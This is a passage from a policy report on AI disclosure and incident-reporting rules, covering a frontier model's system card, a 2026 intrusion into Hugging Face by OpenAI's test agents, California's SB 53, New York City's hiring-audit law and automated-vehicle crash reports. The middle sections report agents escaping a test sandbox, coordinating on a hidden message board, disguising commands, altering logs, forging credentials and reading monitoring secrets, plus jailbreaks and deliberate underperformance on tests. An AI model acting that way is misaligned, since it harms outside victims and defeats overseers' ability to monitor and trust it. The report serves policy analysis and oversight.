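The study also describes comparisons with a different scope. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas and covers company practices beyond frameworks, while several surveys compare the contents of frameworks without scoring them. Readers cannot tell from a framework score whether a system card reports the tests fully or correctly, so they have to examine the results one by one.

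### What an outsider can check in a system card

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is fairly detailed and includes results that embarrass OpenAI. Some of the evidence comes from public tests, but some of the most important conclusions depend on tests or documents that outsiders cannot examine.

| Evidence | What OpenAI reported | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of flaws in web applications | 90% success on 34 of its 40 challenges | Can rerun the benchmark, but the card does not identify the six missing challenges |
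| Professional hacking puzzles | About the same as the previous Codex model | The puzzles are public, but OpenAI chose and graded the set |
| Cyber Range, OpenAI's simulated networks | Passed 12 of 15 scenarios | Can read descriptions of the scenarios, but cannot run them |
| Two tests of AI research skill based on OpenAI's internal work | Close to or slightly below the previous model | Cannot repeat either test |
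| Tests by outside organisations | Mixed results, which OpenAI summarized | Can compare the summary with anything the testers publish |
| Internal Safeguards Report | A public summary | Cannot see the full report |

CVE-Bench is the easiest of these to check. OpenAI says it skipped six challenges because of technical problems in adapting the test. The model's score on the full benchmark would have been about 77% if it had failed all six and about 92% if it had solved them all. An outsider who repeats the test may still get a different result, because OpenAI trained the public model to refuse some harmful requests and sends some high-risk traffic to a weaker model.

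In the Cyber Range evaluation, OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if the model succeeded at least once. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt would pass a scenario about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). The reported pass rate of 80% shows that the model could complete most of the scenarios, but not how reliably. Counting a single success as a pass is a sensible way to look for dangerous abilities, since an attacker can also try repeatedly, but readers would have learned much more from the number of successes in each scenario.

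OpenAI used the two tests of AI research skill to rule out the High level for self-improvement, which it equates with the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer. One test uses 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Outsiders have neither the problems nor the code, so they cannot tell whether the test was hard enough or the grading fair. Keeping a test private makes its questions less likely to end up in a model's training data, but a trusted outside tester could run it without publishing it.

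Outside testers examined other parts of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that worked across many kinds of forbidden cyber request. Apollo Research found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models and that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests. These findings carry more weight than OpenAI's own because the testers had less reason to make the model look good, but readers of the card still depend on OpenAI's account of what the testers found.

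The card also reports that red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's automated cyber monitor and found six complete ones. OpenAI decided that these did not require delaying the release, partly because it had other safeguards. The evidence that those safeguards were sufficient is in the internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI withheld in part because it could help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish it, but California does not require OpenAI to show it to a regulator either.

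## The unauthorized intrusions of 2026 and the duty to report them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its agents were responsible. California officials then concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed other intrusions over the summer, so the new reporting duties can now be compared with real events.

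### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

The break-in lasted three days, but OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. Its technical report of 26 August gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software repository. OpenAI took the repository offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

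According to OpenAI, the staff who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet know about it.

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July and continued until 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its own systems. The next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

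OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to suspect its own agents, and one more day to tell the public. It made the connection 23 days after the June alert and 55 days after the first observation in May. A shorter legal deadline would have done little to speed up disclosure, because nearly all the delay came before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

OpenAI's first public account also needed correcting. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report shows that the decisive alert came three days after Hugging Face published, and that it concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI also wrote at first that the agents had broken in to steal test solutions. Outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents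 had used accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying the owners of affected services.

These changes show the weakness of a single early report. If SB 53 had applied from 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks before the fuller account appeared. The law would then have allowed, but not required, OpenAI to amend the report.

It is less clear when OpenAI told governments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no dates. European Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed them before it informed the public.

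### What the investigators agreed not to examine

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack and draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. It found that around 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

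The investigators did not examine OpenAI's own conduct. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's summary, lists the subjects that the agreement with OpenAI excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security compromise extended;
- how well OpenAI investigated the attack;
- whether its planned remedies would be effective.

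OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Even within that period, the researchers saw almost nothing from before 7 July. METR reports seeing only one agent's record from before OpenAI replaced the compromised repository on 6 July. OpenAI told the researchers that the replacement had erased the earlier messages from the board, though its technical report says it preserved the old repository's storage.

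In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. METR partly fills this gap with its finding that OpenAI told the agents to use one specified vulnerability and warned them that other methods would fail the test.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the investigation. METR wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed because the records were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did much of the reading, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it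 read.

METR also acknowledged that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

The dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed warnings come from OpenAI alone. METR did not see the company's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. Some of the dates embarrass OpenAI, which makes them more believable, but no independent party has established whether there were other warnings. METR has since called for investigations into root causes, including whether a company's training encouraged the misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that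 a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

Public authorities can go further because they can compel answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, according to Mission Local, and members of Congress have demanded records with little success. All of them could act only because the attack was already public.

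### The other intrusions

The Hugging Face attack is the best documented of the year's cases. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking when Reuters reported it in September. KQED describes another case in which an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's cases occurred during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. Meta has said its models also broke into outside systems during testing.

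The table gives the known dates, with the delay counted from the start of each event to its publication.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim or government told | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; EU before OpenAI's announcement; US authorities, date unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 days, 10 days |
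| OpenAI: accounts on four other services, same attack | From 9 July or earlier | Unknown | Notices still going out on 28 July | 28 July | At least 19 days |
| OpenAI: exposed Hugging Face accounts, apparently unrelated work | 26 May | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Up to 92 days |
| OpenAI: German website | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, by Reuters | Over 3 months |
| OpenAI: post to GitHub | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 20 July | Unknown |
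| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | EU before publication, exact date unknown | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest, if it was in April |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Between 21 July and 26 August | Unknown |

The date the developer found out is known for only one case in seven. Reporting deadlines generally run from that date, so in the other cases an outsider could not tell whether the company had met its deadline, even if the law had clearly applied. The Hugging Face case also has the shortest known delay, probably because the victim was a technology company that caught the intruders itself and chose to publish. The owner of a small website might never learn whose agents had broken in.

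The table is certainly incomplete. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models left their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. KQED noted in July that several large developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, had disclosed no such incidents, but that this did not mean none had occurred.

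### Whether SB 53 required a report

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 are easy to rule out. The clauses on model weights and on loss of control apply only when someone is hurt, and the attack injured nobody, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The damage also fell far short of the threshold in the clause on catastrophic harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial harm as limited.

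The remaining clause, on deception, applies only if OpenAI's agents deceived the company to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's findings in August strengthened the case that they had. In roughly 7% of the records METR examined, agents ran one command but made it look as if they had run another. Agents also tried to alter logs of their own actions.

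OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their records and fail them for cheating. Greenblatt adds that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, and that the false commands the researchers found were small tests, easy to spot. But the scorer and the logs belonged to OpenAI, and the clause doesn't require the model to deceive a person. OpenAI also reported that agents had forged administrator credentials, which its systems accepted. In ordinary language, forging a credential to get past a company's access controls is a deceptive technique against that company.

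The clause protects only the developer's own controls, so what the agents did inside OpenAI is more relevant to it than their attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that on 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Obtaining those credentials comes closer to subverting OpenAI's monitoring than anything the agents did to Hugging Face, though it is not the same as using them to disable the tool. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine this episode.

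Commentators disagree about whether the evaluation exception applies. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, while Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply. The wording supports Arnold and Llerena, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a flaw in a target program, and OpenAI's instructions limited agents to one flaw in that program. A test of hacking skill that forbids other methods is not designed to get a model to deceive the company running it.

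OpenAI could argue that getting around security controls was the behaviour it wanted to see, since it wrote that the test prompts models to use "complex attack paths" and it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. However, it wanted the models to do this to the target program, and it had set up other controls specifically to keep the agents inside the test. If the exception covered anything a model did during any security test, the word "designed" would have no purpose.

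The condition about catastrophic risk therefore best supports the view that OpenAI had no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to satisfy, because most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible harm somewhat, and this attack fell far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The link to deception is also weak if the false commands were only small experiments.

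OpenAI's own statements support the view that the attack showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The company called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later described it as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. SB 53 counts a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe, so evidence that models can carry out such attacks together is relevant to the risk. But the statute sets no baseline for measuring a material increase, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

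The state could still learn about the attack from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that large developers must send it. Even if the law had required an incident report, the report could have been a few sentences long. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report need not answer, including how long the breach went undetected, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly the company warned those affected. OpenAI voluntarily answered some of these questions in August.

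### The same attack under the other laws

New York's and Illinois's incident duties begin in January 2027, so neither applied in July 2026. Both states use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so whether a similar intrusion must be reported there would depend on the same argument about catastrophic risk.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would probably have led to a different result. It covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, and the attack involved both. The Act would still have required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which is a real obstacle. But that evidence could have come from the whole attack, whereas only the deception counts under the current definition.

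The EU Code of Practice fits the attack best because its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks even when nobody is hurt. However, an internal research model did most of the hacking, and it is unclear how far the AI Act covers models that never reach the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to METR. That may be enough for the Code to apply, since it covers harm to which a model contributes indirectly.

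| Rule | Clause that fits best | Would it require a report? | Deadline, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Deception | Arguable; depends on catastrophic risk | 4 August |
| New York, June 2025 version | Autonomous behaviour or failed controls | Probably | 23 July |
| New York, current version | Deception | Same as California | 23 July |
| Illinois | Deception | Same as California | 23 July |
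| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Yes under the Code, less certain under the Act | 25 July |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before all of these deadlines. For this attack, a legal duty would have mattered mainly by making disclosure compulsory and specifying what it had to cover. A duty could have mattered much more for the German website case, which OpenAI had still not disclosed when Reuters reported it more than three months later.

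### The hearing of 10 August

On 10 August, the California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local, in its account of the hearing, did not explain which condition he thought OpenAI's case did not meet.

He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports. The public did not yet have METR's evidence about false commands and altered logs, which bears directly on the deception clause. Cal OES may have known more than the public did. But if it relied on OpenAI's July statements, it had good reason to reconsider the question in September, and there is no public sign that it did.

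A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This describes the law correctly, and Cal OES has no power to change the threshold. An agency that received a report of every stolen password at every AI company would also have trouble finding the important reports.

But the critics are asking for reports on a much narrower set of cases, in which a company's own model breaks into somebody else's computers without instructions to do so. Even if the Governor's "dozens" of incidents all met that description, officials could read dozens of short reports. California already requires hacked companies to disclose certain data breaches. KQED notes that no comparable public disclosure rule covers a developer whose models escape, so the victim of an AI attack may have a clearer duty to disclose it than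 the company whose agents carried it out.

Arnold and Llerena make a more basic objection to the threshold. If companies must report only events that kill people or cause enormous damage, governments will mostly receive reports of disasters they already know about. The deception clause could bring earlier warnings, but a developer has to decide whether there was deception and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows a report is due. Often it can decide only after an investigation, which the report is supposed to help start.

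Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no frontier company's conduct met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. If a threshold is so high that nobody is expected to reach it, the absence of reports can't show whether companies are obeying the law.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong. In September he told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode made the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have given the state a start on mandatory audits and on measures to prevent loss of control. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate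 the training methods involved. Nobody can know whether an audit would have caught the warning signs in May, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's records would have had a reason to look for them.

### Proposed amendments

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. OpenAI wanted monitoring during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

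Under the wording The Next Web quotes, a serious incident would have to threaten both an outside organisation's security controls and its confidential data. The attack on Hugging Face meets this definition because the agents downloaded private code. The hijacking of the German website might not, since taking over a website doesn't necessarily expose confidential data. The break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July would fall outside the definition because it involved no third party. The definition would cover more of the known cases if either threat were enough, and a separate clause could cover attacks on the developer's own safeguards.

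The strongest part of OpenAI's request concerns monitoring. The company's main failure in July was not recognising its own agents' attack, and a duty to report known incidents cannot correct that failure.

Monitoring costs money, however, and critics suspected OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that stricter rules could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument about small companies when it lobbied for fewer state requirements in 2025. Kimura's objection is weaker against a law that applies only to developers of the largest models, and lawmakers could limit the costliest duties to developers above the revenue threshold.

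Arnold and Llerena propose wider changes that would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety measures. An agency would have the power to refine these categories and to investigate. A company could send a brief notice while dealing with an incident and a full account afterwards, and could combine less serious events in periodic reports.

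If companies had been required to report unauthorized internet access by agents within 15 days, OpenAI would have had to report its observation of 26 May by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. This assumes that the 15 days began when an internal team saw the problem. If they began only when senior staff understood what it meant, the report would have come after the attack. The law would therefore need to define discovery, which SB 53 does not. An early report would also have helped only if someone at the agency had asked why agents had reached the internet and whether they could do it again.

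Newsom took up part of this agenda on 18 September. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hacks. He also asked for proposals on outside evaluators, independent verification of companies' frameworks and a way to shut down dangerous models. The agencies had until 16 November, and their work could be the basis for a special legislative session.

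The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's announcement, it recommends more incident reporting and baseline state safety standards. Companies would have to prepare independently verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors. The announcement does not define the new reportable incidents or give a deadline for reporting them. The Legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law.

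The report also recommends independent testing at every stage of a model's development, including training. That would put outside testers inside companies during training, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission. The state might not learn what the testers saw unless the new law required them to report it.

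## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software

New York City has required companies to publish independent tests of AI systems since July 2023, two and a half years before SB 53 took effect. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. Researchers have searched for the published tests, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law, so there is much more evidence about compliance with this law than with the frontier AI laws.

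### What employers must publish

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The employer must also post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

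The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that selects candidates, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 of 200 men advance (50%) and 40 of 100 women do (40%), the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

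Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. A sample audit in the city's rule gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. Under the law, an employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. It gives a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, which equals one violation a day at $1,500.

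### How an employer decides whether the law applies

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the city's 2023 rule explains what this means. An employer has to comply only if it does at least one of the following:

- relies on the tool's score, ranking or other output alone;
- gives that output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

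Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and gives the interview and the references 30% each. It must publish an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second weights all three equally, so it need not publish anything unless it lets the score overrule the other two. Applicants cannot see these weights, and even the employer may not know how much its managers rely on the score.

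Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and it provides no formal way to challenge their decision. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that companies fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions.

The city revised its definition during two rounds of public comment, and the second draft changed it "to ensure greater focus". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that industry lobbying had influenced the definition. Some employers had practical worries. The hospital group NYU Langone wrote, in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, and that waiting 10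 business days would slow the hiring of nurses. That is a fair argument for a shorter notice period, but it does little to justify leaving tools out of the audits.

The rule-making also delayed enforcement by about six months. In December 2022 the city, citing the number of comments, moved the start from 1 January to 15 April 2023 (Debevoise, *New York City Delays Enforcement of Its Automated Employment Decision Tool Law*, 2022). It postponed enforcement again, to 5 July, when it issued the final rule (Morgan Lewis, *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law*, 2023). The narrow definition has a more lasting effect than these postponements because it reduces what employers publish every year.

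### The search for audits

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what a job seeker could find. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, plus top internship providers and employers whose audits they already knew about. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 trained students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked what the students found and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

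They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation without knowing whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and the second column of the table applies the city's rule to each.

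| Why an investigator found nothing | Would this be lawful? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | Yes |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | No, if the tool meets the definition |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition | Yes, if it is right |
| It is still looking for an auditor | No, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds it | No, if it uses the tool |
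| It sends its notices by email or post | Yes, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Probably not, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had published an audit. The compliance rate is very uncertain because it depends on how many employers the law covered. It was about 5% if the law applied to all 267, 14% if it applied to 100, and 100% if it applied only to the 14 that published. Even this range assumes that all 14 had to publish, and some may have done so out of caution. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

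A survey of the employers was inconclusive. Of the 26 that completed it, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. The law may therefore have changed that company's behaviour without producing a document for the researchers to count.

The study has other limits. The employers mostly offered professional jobs, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Because the list deliberately included employers with known audits, the share of all employers that publish an audit may be lower than 5%.

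Other searches found few audits. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reported that searches and tips from lawyers and auditors had uncovered five companies' results by September. But Wright and colleagues had found 14 employers' reports within a month of the law taking effect. Gerchick and colleagues searched for well over a year and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so researchers cannot be sure they have counted even the published ones correctly.

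### What the published audits leave out

By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. Employers often posted a new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have broken the rule on yearly audits or stopped using the tools.

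The law requires the date on which the employer first used the tool, but this date was missing for 86% of the audits. In 83%, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out of the calculation.

Missing data can change an impact ratio substantially. Suppose the earlier example also included 50 applicants whose sex was not recorded, all of them women. The women's selection rate would be 27% (40/150) if the tool rejected all 50 and 60% (90/150) if it selected them all. With the men's rate fixed at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, but the reported ratio would be 0.8.

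Gerchick and colleagues applied the same method to the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

The prescribed formula also poorly measures how employers use some tools. For software that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could report equal shares above the median while interviewing almost nobody from one group. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a reader often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. If there is too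 little real data, the auditor may use test data, which in one case consisted of scores from a random number generator.

Employers may also withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing an audit could give a federal agency or a private plaintiff evidence, and a discrimination suit may cost far more than the city's penalty.

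The larger collection weakens this suspicion somewhat. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, so many employers publish unflattering figures. Nobody outside the companies knows how the unpublished audits compare.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set.

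The 17 potential violations are unproven, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few close calls. Both sets of reviewers had the same public documents. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed the department's procedures. Department staff had not used their enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A review of posted audits would also miss any employer that failed to post a required audit.

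The department relied on complaints to find such employers, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that they knew of no complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if most callers could not get through, and job seekers who never received a notice would often have no reason to call.

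The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations are the most useful of these changes, because officials can judge whether the law applies by seeing how a manager uses a score, which they cannot learn from the published documents alone.

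### What changed in 2026

The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September, Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department also issued a policy statement in the autumn warning against using algorithms in ways that might harm workers or consumers.

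It is less clear how far the department can investigate an employer that says the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively. WilmerHale says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it is describing the department's general powers under consumer protection law. The $131.5 million DoorDash settlement that WilmerHale highlights concerned delivery workers' pay. Gerchick and colleagues, publishing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144.

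The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees, which could supply evidence for a wider definition. Illinois's draft rules offer a model. They would require notice whenever an employer uses AI to "influence or facilitate" a covered employment decision, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Under that wording, both employers in the CV example would have to give notice, whatever weight they gave the score.

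Wright and colleagues similarly want the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. One advantage of the current definition is that it rewards employers for relying less on software. But managers who reject applicants may be just as biased, and no law requires an audit of their decisions.

### Which problems carry over to frontier AI

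The number of companies makes the biggest difference. One university's study started with a list of 568 employers, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an official could write to all of them. The frontier laws also define coverage by two quantities, computing operations and revenue, although outsiders cannot easily verify the first. Coverage under the city's law depends on how much weight a manager gives to a score. New York State's public list of registered developers should make a missing company easy to spot.

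Incident reporting has the same problem. A developer that sends California no reports may have had no critical safety incidents, decided that its incidents did not meet the definition, or concealed them. The public has less information than in New York City because it cannot see the reports that developers do file. States could reduce the uncertainty by requiring developers to keep a short log of the events they considered and decided not to report, with a reason for each. There are so few companies that officials could read the logs.

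Local Law 144 prescribes a formula for bias audits, while frontier developers largely choose their own tests. A common formula makes results comparable, but the city's experience shows that it can also measure the wrong thing.

Auditors of frontier models should get access more easily than auditors of hiring software in New York. Most employers there lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's data or code. Cen and Alur add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. A frontier developer, by contrast, holds its own model and records, and Illinois will entitle auditors to the material they reasonably need.

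Frontier AI developers also have reason to fear lawsuits, since a plaintiff may use a damaging test result they publish as evidence. Enforcing frontier disclosure rules also requires officials who can recognise a deficient report. New York City's department missed most of the potential violations in documents anyone could read, and a frontier regulator will have to judge technical summaries that outsiders cannot check.

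## Crash and test reports for automated driving

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), named each company that must report to it. This avoided a problem with New York City's hiring law, which lets employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Since 2021, the makers and operators of automated vehicles have had to tell NHTSA about certain crashes within days. California also required companies that test self-driving cars to report each year how often their drivers or software switched the automation off. Both duties have produced many reports, but outsiders have struggled to learn much from them.

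### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems and automated driving systems. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both Level 2 systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

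Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, a crash on a public road can be reportable if the vehicle's automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software handed back control a second before impact. The other reporting thresholds depend on the harm and the technology.

| Most serious result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving |
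|---|---|---|
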